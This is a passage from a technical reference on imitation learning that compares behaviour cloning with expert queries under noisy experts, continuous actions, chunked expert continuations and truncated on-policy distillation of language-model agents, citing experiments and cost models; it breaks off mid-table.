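An engineer often wants the policy that the expert was trying to follow, without the expert's slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model this with an expert who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes one drawn from a noise distribution. The expert executes these slips, so they affect what happens next. The learner's error is how much its episodes differ from those of an expert who never slips.

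With deterministic policies, the number of demonstrations in their guarantee for cloning grows by a factor of (1 − η)^−(H+2), even if the engineer knows η and the noise distribution:

| Noise rate η | H = 10 | H = 31 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 5.4 | 187 |
| 20% | 15 | 1,578 | 7.7 billion |

A demonstration shows how the expert handles the last step of an ordinary drive only if nothing went wrong earlier. With a 20% chance of a slip at each step, only 0.1% of 31-step demonstrations contain no slip. The rest may end in states that the expert would never reach without noise. As a rule of thumb, noise becomes a serious problem for cloning when the noise rate η is well above 1/H, where H is the number of steps.

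The factor of 1,578 comes from an upper bound. Sriraman and colleagues' worst-case example gives a factor of η(1 − η)^−(H+1), which is about 250 at the same noise and length. Both factors grow at the same exponential rate, and a corollary extends the result to every method that learns from noisy demonstrations alone.

Queries help because the learner controls the car, so an expert's slip spoils one label without affecting the next state. Over many rollouts, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. On the order of H² log|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²) rollouts are enough for NAIL, Sriraman and colleagues' variant of DAgger, to reach an error of ε. This bound also covers random experts, for which cloning's bound is larger than the one in the table. Without the common factor log|Π|/ε², the general formulas at 20% noise give about 6,300 demonstrations against 1,500 rollouts at H = 31, and about 31 billion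 against 16,000 at H = 100. Demonstrations could therefore still be the better choice on short tasks if each interactive label costs several times as much as a demonstrated one.

If the clean expert is deterministic, the result for queries is much stronger. The bound no longer depends on the horizon, and the learner does not need to know the noise as long as it is limited and spread over enough actions. Noise of at most 20% spread evenly over seven actions increases the number of rollouts by a factor of only about 1.7, whatever their length.

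Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had to add 31 digits from 0 to 6 and give the remainder after division by 7, writing down the running remainder at each step. The noisy teacher replaced each remainder with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong digit it produced only random ones. This is harsher than the independent errors assumed in the theory. Only about 0.3% of demonstrations, fewer than 9,000 out of 3 million, stayed correct to the end. Cloning learnt fastest of all the methods with a clean teacher. With the noisy teacher, it failed even after 3 million demonstrations, while NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

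Interaction alone was not enough, since standard on-policy distillation also failed. This method trains a student language model on its own generated text while a teacher scores each token. In the standard version, the student chooses each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, and a wrong digit early in the sum makes the rest of the teacher's feedback useless. With NAIL, the student always chooses its most probable token, so it avoids errors from random sampling.

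The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a 270-million-parameter version that solved 9% of the problems before training. Sriraman and colleagues made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, until it solved none of the problems and often wrote random characters. Cloning and standard distillation reduced the student's score to 0%. According to the appendix, both versions of NAIL raised it above 9%, although the main text reports an improvement for only one. Temperature distorts every prediction instead of adding occasional slips, so this test is further from the theory.

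### When actions are continuous

Counting surviving candidates only works when the learner can match the expert exactly, so it fails for actions such as steering angles, which can take any value. A learner that copies an angle to within a hundredth of a degree still hasn't matched it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give the example of an unknown function whose slope never exceeds 1, observed without noise at n random points. A learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of an exact match at a new point is zero. The learner then disagrees with the expert on every drive, so a bound of R times the chance of disagreement is just R, which rules nothing out.

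Small errors can compound even in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks where the system is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control. The learner's actions can be very accurate on the expert's states, yet its error when it acts by itself is larger by a factor of at least order 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^H is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200. The result applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, if the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has no randomness that varies with the state.

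Imitation can make a stable system unstable, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a car drifts back towards the centre line when the policy doesn't steer, halving its distance from the line at every step. The expert drives exactly on the line, so the demonstrations contain no corrections. The fitted policy might then steer slightly the wrong way when the car is off the line, adding 0.55 times the current distance. Each step would then multiply the distance by 1.05 instead of 0.5, and 1 centimetre would become 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

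The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but can destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are too few to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would imitate either expert poorly. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, policies learnt by ordinary cloning drifted badly. In the long run, they did worse than even random control inputs, whose errors did not build up.

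These are worst cases, and cloning worked at 500 steps on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Systems that are unstable when left alone, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, are harder. For some of them, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error.

### Action chunks and deliberate noise

An engineer working with continuous actions can try two less demanding remedies before querying the expert. One is the *action chunk*, a series of steps that the learner plans from one observation and executes without taking another. Unlike a query chunk, an action chunk contains nothing supplied by the expert.

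Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently long action chunks prevent error from growing exponentially if the system is stable when left alone. In the car example, suppose the learner plans four steps at a time. It still steers wrongly at the first step, which multiplies the car's distance from the line by 1.05. But it plans the other three steps on the assumption that this correction will work, so it leaves the wheel straight and the distance halves at each step. After four steps, the distance is 0.13 times its original value. However, the learner cannot react to anything unexpected until the chunk ends.

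Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy outputs a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and cancels small disturbances. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, chunks of 4 and 8 actions reduced the error of a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random values.

For systems that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations. A car, for example, then strays slightly from the centre line, and the expert's next actions show how to return. In the simulated HalfCheetah task, where a two-legged figure runs, cloning with enough of this noise performed about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly. In the Humanoid task, DAgger sometimes did worse than adding noise, partly because the poorly trained learner produced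 poor rollouts. They conclude that repeated queries are unnecessary in this setting.

Their theory assumes that the expert can recover from the disturbances. A simulated expert can do this at no risk, but disturbing a person's steering on a real road may be more dangerous than asking for labels afterwards. The engineer controls the deliberate noise, unlike the slips in the previous results, and can keep the expert's intended action as the label. Uncontrolled slips have some of the same benefit. In some of Sriraman and colleagues' runs with moderate noise or shorter sums, cloning learnt faster from a slightly noisy teacher than from a clean one.

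### Experts outside the policy class

Sometimes no candidate policy can reproduce the expert, perhaps because a human driver sees more than the car's camera does or the student model is much smaller than its teacher. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε on the expert's states, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning by error counting has an extra term of order RHε that more demonstrations cannot remove. When R = H, this term is the classical H²ε. Log-loss cloning avoids the factor of H only if some candidate stays close to the expert over entire episodes, which is a stronger requirement than a small ε.

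The GSM-8K experiment may be an example. Sampling at normal temperature, the teacher solved about 60% of the problems. Every interactive method did much better than cloning, and the best brought the small student to roughly 40%. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the advantage over cloning to the student probably being unable to represent its teacher, though they did not repeat the test with a student of the teacher's size. Queries let such a student concentrate on the text it produces, but they cannot supply missing information, as the aircraft controller without a memory showed.

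### What to check before paying for queries

An engineer can test for most of these conditions with the existing demonstrations, a few repeated labels and some trial rollouts.

1. Clone with log loss and set some demonstrations aside for testing. If the loss on these keeps falling as the training set grows, and the rollouts improve with it, keep buying demonstrations. In Walker2d, this loss predicted the reward well. With squared error, policies with similar test losses sometimes earned very different rewards.
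2. Check whether the program has separate parameters for each step. If it does and mistakes are easy to recover from, queries can save episodes. Sharing one policy across the steps may be cheaper still.
3. Ask the expert about the same states twice, some time apart. If slips are independent, the answers differ in about 2η of cases, so half the rate of disagreement is an estimate of η. Multiply it by H. If the result is well below 1, demonstrations should be enough. If it is 3 or more, queries are probably worth their price, with the learner taking its most probable action at each step. But first make sure that the differing answers are mistakes, because an expert who alternates between two good actions gives no such reason to query.
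4. With continuous actions, look for policies that match the test demonstrations closely but drift further and further off course in rollouts. Then disturb the system slightly while replaying a fixed series of actions. If the disturbance fades, try longer action chunks. If it grows, add noise to the demonstrations, and use queries where that would be unsafe.
5. See whether the training loss itself levels off at a high value. If a larger model or an extra sensor lowers it, the expert was probably outside the policy class. Where memory or hardware limits rule out a larger policy, labels on the learner's own states are the better purchase.

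## Setting how long the expert continues

After deciding to collect expert labels on the learner's own rollouts, an engineer must choose the query chunk length k. DAgger sets k to 1. At the other extreme, the expert takes over and acts until the episode ends. Many real interventions fall in between. For example, a driving instructor who grabs the wheel usually holds it for a few seconds. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, note that a short corrective segment may cost less than separate queries about each of its states, but they leave the cost of segments to future work.

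### A bound for chunks of any length

The learner makes at most Hε mistakes in an episode with one label per query, and at most H²ε with full demonstrations. The bound for lengths in between is an elementary result derived for this reference, not a published theorem.

Suppose the final policy drives complete episodes of H steps, each divided into blocks of k steps. At the start of each block, the engineer saves the state, and the expert drives for k steps from a copy of that state while the learner's own run continues undisturbed. The expert's steps form the labelled chunks, and ε is the average rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert on the states in these chunks. A mistake is any step of the learner's own run where the learner's action differs from the expert's.

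1. As in the proof for behaviour cloning, the learner and the expert pass through identical states from the start of each block until the learner first disagrees.
2. The learner can therefore leave the expert's path only once per block. The chance that it does so is at most the sum of its error rates on the k labelled states, which averages kε.
3. After leaving the path, the learner may be in states that no label covers. In the worst case it errs on every remaining step of the block, which makes at most k mistakes.
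4. At the next block, the expert starts again from wherever the learner has got to, so the count begins afresh.
5. The expected number of mistakes per block is at most k × kε on average. An episode has H/k blocks, so

expected mistakes per episode ≤ Hkε.

The limit on mistakes is Hε when k = 1 and H²ε when k = H. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 mistakes at k = 1, 1 at k = 10 and 10 at k = 100.

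The factor k appears because only the first state of each chunk is certain to be one the learner reached by itself. For example, if the learner drifts onto the verge and the expert takes over for 20 steps but is back on the road after 3, the other 17 labels show ordinary driving. A learner that cannot get off the verge may spend all 20 steps there, although only one of those positions has a label.

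Recoverability turns mistakes into costs. One mistake adds at most μ to the cost of the episode, so a block in which the learner leaves the path adds at most kμ, and never more than H. This gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Hε × min(kμ, H).

At k = 1, the bound is DAgger's μHε. Once k reaches H/μ, it equals the classical H²ε bound for cloning. On a 100-step road where a mistake adds at most 3 to the total loss (μ = 3), chunks of 34 steps or more therefore have no better bound than cloning. If a mistake can add 30, the same is true for chunks of 4 steps or more.

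The bound assumes that the chunks start in states the final policy reached. If an earlier policy was used instead, its chunks may start in states the final policy never visits, and a low error rate there would guarantee nothing about the final policy. When data is collected over several rounds, DAgger's online-learning argument shows that at least one policy in the series satisfies the bound, with ε now the average over rounds of each policy's error on the chunks from its own rollouts.

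The learner's run must also continue from the state where the expert took over, not from where the expert stopped. Otherwise, the expert's actions would partly determine where later chunks start. This is easy in a simulator, which can save and copy the learner's state. With a real car, the engineer would instead end each rollout at one randomly chosen chunk start and let the expert drive k steps from there. Averaged over many rollouts, this estimates the same ε, but each chunk requires a separate learner drive.

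### Choosing k on a fixed budget

Without an overhead per query, the bound would always favour k = 1, so the following illustrative model includes one. Its assumptions are simple enough to check.

Let one query cost c0 plus c1 for each label, or c0 + c1k in total. Hoque and colleagues' formula has this shape, with two switches of control as c0 and one expert action as c1. Assume that ε falls in proportion to one over the total number of labels, and that the learner's mistakes per step on its own rollouts are

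ε(1 + α(k − 1)).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far mistakes spread through states that the chunks leave unlabelled. At α = 0, the learner's rollouts have the same error rate as the chunks. At α = 1, the formula gives the worst case, kε. A learner that is equally likely to leave the path at any step and then errs until the block ends has α = 0.5, because on average it leaves about halfway through.

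A budget T pays for T/(c0 + c1k) queries, each with k labels, so ε is proportional to c0/k + c1. Mistakes per step are therefore proportional to

(c0/k + c1)(1 − α + αk).

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on k. The overhead term c0(1 − α)/k falls as chunks grow, and the persistence term c1αk rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

k = √(c0(1 − α)/(c1α)).

Suppose each query to a human supervisor has 60 seconds of overhead and each label takes 2 seconds. The best k is then about 55 steps for α = 0.01, 16 for α = 0.1 and 5 for α = 0.5. The table shows how many mistakes remain under the same budget at different values of k, scaled so that k = 1 equals 100.

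| k | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 23 | 32 | 68 |
| 16 | 11 | 23 | 79 |
| 55 | 8 | 32 | 140 |
| 100 | 8 | 46 | 212 |

An engineer who knows nothing about α could reasonably start at 16 steps, which in each of the three columns leaves at most 40% more mistakes than that column's best length. A length of 55 steps does well if mistakes rarely persist, but is worse than single labels if they often do. The size of the budget does not affect the best k. The best k grows with the square root of the overhead, so it doubles when the overhead quadruples.

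Two of the model's simplifications favour long chunks. It assumes that consecutive labels are as useful as scattered ones, and it counts the overhead once per chunk. An expert who can label a complete recorded rollout in one sitting incurs the overhead only once for all H states, so k = 1 is the better choice. Longer chunks make sense when the expert has to take the controls to judge what is right, or when each query concerns a new situation. An engineer who must vouch for behaviour in rare situations may also want a smaller k than the budget calculation gives. If each chunk needs its own learner drive, the time for that drive belongs in c0, which increases the best k.

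### Measuring how far mistakes spread

An engineer can estimate α by freezing the current policy and comparing two error rates. The policy first drives some fresh episodes, and the expert labels a sample of the states in them one by one. The share of labels that differ from the policy's actions is its error rate on its own rollouts. The expert then continues for k steps from block starts in the same episodes, which gives the error rate on chunks. Neither set of labels may have gone into training, because the policy would have fitted them already. Then

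α = (rate on own rollouts / rate on chunks − 1) / (k − 1).

For example, if k is 10 and the policy errs on 3.8% of its own states but only 2% of chunk states, the ratio is 1.9 and α is 0.9/9 = 0.1. Estimating α precisely takes a lot of data when errors are rare. With 1,000 labels of each kind, these rates give 38 and 20 errors. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.01 to 0.25, and the best k falls from about 50 to 9 across that range. An engineer can therefore use the comparison to choose between short and long chunks, but not to set the exact number of steps.

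A value of α measured at one chunk length also may not hold at another. If a typical mistake lasts 5 steps and then corrects itself, the ratio stops growing once chunks are much longer than 5 steps, but in the model it keeps rising. An engineer who measures α at k = 5 and plans to use chunks of 50 steps should therefore measure it again at k = 50.

Very short interventions can also leave the task unfinished. Hoque and colleagues had a person help a physical robot smooth, align and fold a cloth, with ten trials per method and no further training. Under SafeDAgger's switching rule, the person gave 34 actions with 53 switches of control, or about 1.3 actions per intervention, and the robot finished 2 of the 10 trials. LazyDAgger returns control only when the robot's proposed action closely matches the person's. Under this rule, the person gave 43 actions with 21 switches, or about 4 actions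 per intervention, and the robot finished 8 trials. LazyDAgger took less of the person's time if a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In three simulated locomotion tasks, the corresponding cutoffs were 0, 4.3 and 7.6. The cloth experiment measured success with help available, so it does not show which intervention length teaches a policy best.

### How many turns a teacher model should take

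The most direct test of using k to train a policy comes from language model agents. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as a web search or a file edit, and then reads the result. One step here is a whole turn, which may contain hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The learner is a small *student* model and the expert is a larger *teacher* model.

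A teacher has an overhead too, because it must process the entire history of the task before it can write anything. Providers store this work and typically charge about a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it. But when a teacher takes over a student's rollout, it has no stored work to reuse, so its first turn is charged at the full price. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) gives this as a reason to let the teacher continue for several turns.

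In an invented example, a teacher reads a history of 20,000 tokens and writes 500 tokens per turn, and each output token costs five times as much as an input token. The first turn costs as much as 22,500 input tokens. Each later turn costs about 5,500 if 1,000 tokens of its history are new. In the budget model, c0 is 17,000 and c1 is 5,500, so the best k is about 5 turns for α = 0.1 and 2 for α = 0.5. These chunks are much shorter than the human supervisor's because the overhead costs only as much as about three labels, compared with thirty for the human.

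*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tests different continuation lengths on three tasks: HotpotQA, which asks questions that need several Wikipedia searches; TB-Dev, which involves command-line work; and ALFWorld, which simulates household errands in text. Each student first learns from full teacher demonstrations. It then produces new rollouts, and the teacher takes over each one at a random turn. A fresh copy of the student trains on both the demonstrations and the teacher's continuations. Within each task, the number of takeovers is the same for every k. The table compares longer continuations with a single teacher turn.

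| Task and turn limit | Teacher turns k | Accuracy gain over k = 1, in points | Extra teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 5 turns | 2 | 0.4 | 29% |
| | 3 | 0.5 | 44% |
| | to the end | 0.5 | 50% |
| TB-Dev, 32 turns | 3 | 7.8 | 11% |
| | to the end | 8.4 | 42% |
| ALFWorld, 50 turns | 3 | 0.8 | 18% |
| | 5 | 2.8 | 31% |
| | to the end | 4.6 | 68% |

On HotpotQA and TB-Dev, two or three turns gave almost all the benefit of a full continuation. The TB-Dev figures are uncertain because the test has only 70 tasks; the 95% interval for the gain at k = 3 runs from 0.6 to 15 points. On ALFWorld, students still seemed to gain from turns after the fifth, perhaps because finding an object there can take many steps. But the ALFWorld intervals for the gain over a single turn include zero at both 3 and 5 turns.

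The query costs in the table include the initial demonstrations, so the cost of the continuations alone rose by more than the reported percentages. For ALFWorld, the cost includes only the tokens the teacher wrote, not the overhead of reading the history.

Because the number of takeovers was fixed, a larger k also gave the student more labels. The experiment therefore does not show whether three-turn chunks would beat more single-turn queries at the same total cost, which is the comparison in the budget model. On TB-Dev, spending 11% more on single turns seems unlikely to have raised accuracy by nearly 8 points, but on HotpotQA either option could be better.

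Training on late teacher turns may even lower accuracy. In a second experiment, the teacher took over only where the student had failed, and training used only the continuations that succeeded. On HotpotQA, dropping every teacher turn after the third removed 1.6% of the training tokens and raised accuracy by 0.34 points, with an interval just above zero. On ALFWorld, dropping those after the fifth removed 2.2% and raised accuracy by 1.4 points, though this could be chance. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* suggests that this is because long continuations often come from a teacher that is struggling itself, so its last turns are poor examples.

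On two benchmarks, short continuations also worked better than more demonstrations. On HotpotQA, the student trained with two-turn chunks scored 0.5 points higher than the best student trained on demonstrations alone, at 20% lower teacher cost. On TB-Dev, the student trained with three-turn chunks scored 5.4 points higher at 83% lower cost. On ALFWorld, only full continuations beat the best demonstration-only student, and the difference was too small to be conclusive.

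The lengths in these experiments were chosen by trial and error, and *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* notes that no theoretical rule yet replaces tuning. The bound above would not strictly apply, because all the takeovers came from rollouts of the first student, and the student being tested had since trained on different data.

### Letting the expert finish

*On-policy expert corrections* use the largest possible k. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* for agents that fix software bugs, a task that can take 80 turns.

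1. Draw a switch turn at random between 0 and 30, and let the student work until then.
2. Rewrite the history in the expert's format and let the expert finish the task. The expert receives no hint that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. Run the project's unit tests on the result and discard every trajectory that fails.
4. Discard trajectories in which the agent repeats itself, even if they pass the tests.
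5. Train the student on the expert's turns only. The student's turns remain visible as context but are not targets for imitation.

In one example, a tool that checks configuration files ignores part of its own settings. The student spends 29 turns looking for the cause, repeatedly reading short sections of the same few files. The expert then takes over, reads the rest of the relevant file, finds the two places that handle the setting wrongly, and fixes them. This shows the student how to recover from its own fruitless search, which an expert demonstration from the beginning would not contain.

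The method gives up DAgger's no-regret guarantee, which requires labels on states the learner reaches. Here, only the expert's first turn follows a history that the student produced alone. After that, the expert's own turns increasingly determine what happens. When the switch comes early, k in the bound above is close to H, so the bound is close to H²ε. The student's rollouts also go out of date as it trains, and Lauffer and colleagues suggest that collecting data in several rounds might reduce this problem.

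When the expert continues to the end of the episode, every trajectory ends in a result that unit tests can judge. They can't judge a single corrected action in the middle of a repair. The method also saves computation. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that querying the expert separately at every turn makes it reprocess the history each time, unless engineers find a workaround, while a single switch requires this only once. AggreVaTe also lets the expert finish the episode, but it uses the continuation to estimate the cost of one action, whereas this method uses every expert turn as a training example.

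The larger student had 32 billion parameters, and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lauffer and colleagues tested the student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. After training on 961 corrections and 961 full demonstrations, it solved 39.0% of them, 23 more issues than after training on 2,000 demonstrations alone. Increasing the number of demonstrations in the mixture to 2,000 raised the result to 40.0%. Mixing the two kinds of data also did better than using corrections alone.

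That comparison counts only the trajectories that remained after filtering, so it omits the expert tokens used in failed attempts. On the first set of training tasks, 62% of the attempted corrections solved the problem, but on a harder set only 12% did, or about one in eight. When most attempts fail, the advantage over plain demonstrations may shrink or disappear for a team that pays for every expert token.

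Lauffer and colleagues also tried training on the student's turns along with the expert's. The 32-billion-parameter student then solved 31.8% of the issues, compared with 40.0% when trained on the expert's turns alone. That was barely more than the 31.2% it had solved before this training. A 7-billion-parameter student, tested on a smaller version of the benchmark, solved 17% either way. A trajectory can pass every test and still contain 29 turns of aimless reading, and training on those turns makes the student more likely to repeat them. This doesn't explain why the smaller student was unaffected.

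Even a small share of repetitive trajectories in the training data hurt both students. These trajectories made up 3.6% of the larger student's data, and leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. The smaller student, with 8.5% repetitive data, fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it scored before training. The filter removed any trajectory with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

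The switch turn determines how the episode divides between r and k. Lauffer and colleagues compared switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, with 372 corrections and 372 demonstrations in each group. The students solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the issues. The largest difference is 8 issues out of 500, well within the range of chance, although they conclude that later switches help more. They also converted the histories of 10 tasks into numerical vectors, and the distance between the students' histories and the expert's rose sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and then kept growing. This is a better reason to include some late switches, because early switches alone would miss many of the situations that a student reaches later.

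### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

The student and teacher can also alternate throughout the task. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses DAgger's original mixture, in which the expert controls each step with probability β and labels every step. The student's turns therefore appear in the history but are never imitation targets.

In their experiments, β is 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three, with 512 tasks in each round. Even in the last rounds, the student controls only 40% of the turns, in runs that average 1.7 turns. The chance that it controls any given ten turns in a row is about 1 in 10,000, yet after training it controls every turn. DAgger's proof requires β to fall below 1/H, so its guarantee doesn't cover this schedule.

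A weak student that acts alone soon goes off course, and labels on its failed trajectories are of little use. If the teacher takes a turn every so often, the task keeps progressing, and the data still includes the student's mistakes at every stage.

Li and colleagues compared this with a version where the student acts for up to 40 turns and the teacher then completes the task. That version resembles on-policy expert corrections, except that the teacher also labels the student's opening turns. Both students learnt from the same teacher, a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, excluding 34 that failed to build.

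| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Successful demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher completes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mix by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The teacher labels every turn in the last two rows, so the difference between them comes from who controls the rollout, not from the number of labels per query. Spreading the student's turns through the task seems to work better than putting them all at the beginning, but the gap is only 12 or 13 issues out of 466, which could be chance for either student on its own. The order was the same on a second set of 100 tasks, with gaps of 1 and 2 tasks.

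The demonstrations row is based on only 684 successful trajectories, so the amount of data may explain some of the larger gap to mixing. A separate comparison with the smaller student matched the number of training samples. On 100 of the benchmark's issues, turn-level mixing reached 26% with the most data, while cloning peaked at 20%.

Li and colleagues also directly measured how closely the student matched its teacher. They let the smaller student work alone on 100 tasks and calculated the *reverse KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability for each token to the teacher's, over text the student generates. It is 0 when the two models agree. With demonstrations, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, so the student drifted away from its teacher on its own rollouts while it was still learning from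 the teacher's. With either way of combining student and teacher turns, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

This comparison matches the number of tasks per round for the interactive methods, but not the teacher's cost. When the student controls 40% of the turns, the teacher still has to write an answer for each of those turns, even though the agent never executes it. On-policy expert corrections need no expert output before the switch, but everything the expert writes in a failed attempt is wasted. Neither set of experiments settles which method gives more for the same money, which depends on how often the expert succeeds and how cheaply it can reread a history in which control keeps switching between student and expert.

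## Shortening rollouts when the teacher is a model

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores text that the student has already written, whereas in the agent tasks above it had to write whole turns. Scoring takes little computing time, but generating the student's text takes a lot. Saving time therefore means reducing the learner rollout length r, and researchers proposed several methods for this in 2026.

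### How the teacher scores a text

One training step works as follows.

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, drawing each token at random from its own predicted probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer, and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token gets a score d, the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
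4. The training program makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable, in proportion to the score.
5. The program discards the answer, and the updated student writes new ones.

If g_t is the change to the student's parameters that makes token t more probable, the update is

d_1 g_1 + d_2 g_2 + … + d_r g_r.

For example, if the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the student gives it 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is log 3, or +1.1. Averaged over the student's own text, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from the previous section. Many programs reduce the random error by comparing the two models on the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position, not just the one it wrote.

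The standard version uses r = H and k = 1, as in DAgger. But each label is a set of probabilities instead of a single action, and it is discarded after one update.

In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a training step in which a student with about 1.5 billion parameters answered 16 problems in roughly 1,000 tokens each. The student took 180 seconds to write the answers, the teacher took 7 to score them, and updating the student took another 7. Writing takes longer because a model needs one pass for each token it writes but can score a finished text in a single pass. Eliminating the scoring time would have saved less than 4% of the step, whereas limiting each answer to 100 tokens reduced the step from 194 seconds to 8.

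A trainer can stop an answer early only because this loss credits each token with just its own score. Matching the probabilities of whole answers would also credit a token with all the later scores, since an early choice affects everything after it. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, argue that this longer sum is too noisy. If the errors in the teacher's scores are independent and their typical size at position t is δt, the mean squared error in the first token's total is δ²H(H + 1)(2H + 1)/6 for an answer of H tokens. For a 100-token answer this is about 338,000δ², compared with δ² for the token's own score. Making the answer ten times as long multiplies the total's error by about a thousand.

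The calculation assumes that noise grows with position. Like DAgger, the shorter sum ignores the damage a token does later. But it needs neither a final answer nor any later token, so the trainer can cut the text anywhere and still train on what comes before the cut.

### How far the teacher can be trusted

Standard distillation gives the teacher's score at token 5,000 the same weight as its score at token 5, although by token 5,000 the teacher is scoring text it would probably never have written. Zhou and colleagues had the teacher finish answers that the student had begun on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Starting from the problem alone, the teacher solved 65.3%. After 100 tokens by the student it solved 62.7%, and after 300 it solved 51.75%, only slightly more than the 50.95% the student solved unaided.

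This drop resembles recoverability, since it measures how much the student's start worsens the outcome if the expert acts from then on. But it is an average over many answers, while μ is a maximum over single actions. The drop also doesn't prove that the late scores are bad, because a teacher that can no longer reach the right answer may still score a sensible next token above a senseless one.

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) comes closer to measuring the scores themselves. It tracks the highest probability the teacher gives to any token at each position, and finds that this confidence correlates strongly with the teacher's chance of finishing correctly. Measuring confidence takes almost no computation, so it can replace the slower test.

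*ADWIN* (2026) adds two measures. The teacher's perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens to which it gives a substantial probability, rises towards the end of the student's answers. The share of answers in which every token so far was among the teacher's top few predictions falls quickly. The second measure can exaggerate the problem, because it falls even if the student never gets worse. If each token has a 0.5% chance of lying outside the teacher's top predictions, 61% of answers contain no such token after 100 tokens, but fewer than 1% contain none after 1,000.

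### Cutting at a fixed length or a growing one

Zhang, Chai and colleagues tested two simple schemes. In *truncated* distillation, the student always stops after the first r tokens. In *progressive* distillation, r starts low and grows with the number n of training steps so far:

r = min(H, r₀ + Δ⌊n/m⌋).

The cap on rollout length starts at r₀ and rises by Δ tokens every m steps. In the mathematics runs, it rose by 9 tokens every step, with a maximum of 15,360.

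The two students, R1-Distill and OpenMath, have 1.5 billion parameters each. Each student learned from a teacher of the same size that had been improved with reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three sets of competition problems, and the students could write complete answers to them.

| Training rollouts | R1-Distill score | Hours | OpenMath score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.8 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 39.6 |
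| Growing | 55.1 | 10.1 | 73.5 | 10.0 |
| First 50% | 55.1 | 18.1 | 73.7 | 20.0 |
| First 25% | 55.0 | 10.2 | 73.9 | 10.4 |
| First 10% | 53.3 | 5.3 | 74.1 | 5.2 |

Rollouts cut to a quarter of the maximum length gave the same accuracy as full rollouts and took about a third of the time for one student and a quarter for the other. At 10% of the maximum length (1,536 tokens), the R1-Distill student lost 1.5 points while the OpenMath student gained 1.1. Two of the three tests each contain only the 30 problems from one year of a competition, so differences of about a point mean little.

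Training with the growing cap took almost exactly as long as training with the cap fixed at a quarter of the full length, and the growing cap probably never reached the full length. With 64 problems per step, two passes through the roughly 17,000 training problems take about 530 steps, which would raise the cap by only about 4,800 tokens. If so, the mathematics results compare two ways of truncating rollouts and don't test a curriculum that ends in complete answers.

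Complete rollouts mattered much more in a simulated control task of 50 steps, where the student had to steer around an obstacle to reach the teacher's target. Full and growing rollouts both led to a 100% success rate. Training on the first quarter of each rollout gave 93%, but training on the first fifth gave 0%, because the student learnt which way to set off but not how to get past the obstacle. The two cuts differed by only two or three steps, so the success of one cut doesn't show that a slightly shorter one will work.

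### Stopping after the first hundred tokens

Zhou and colleagues cut rollouts much earlier, usually after 100 tokens. For the student in their timing experiment, limits from 50 to 200 tokens all worked about equally well, and better than full rollouts. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy for four of their pairs.

| Student and teacher | Student before | Teacher | Full rollouts | First 100 tokens |
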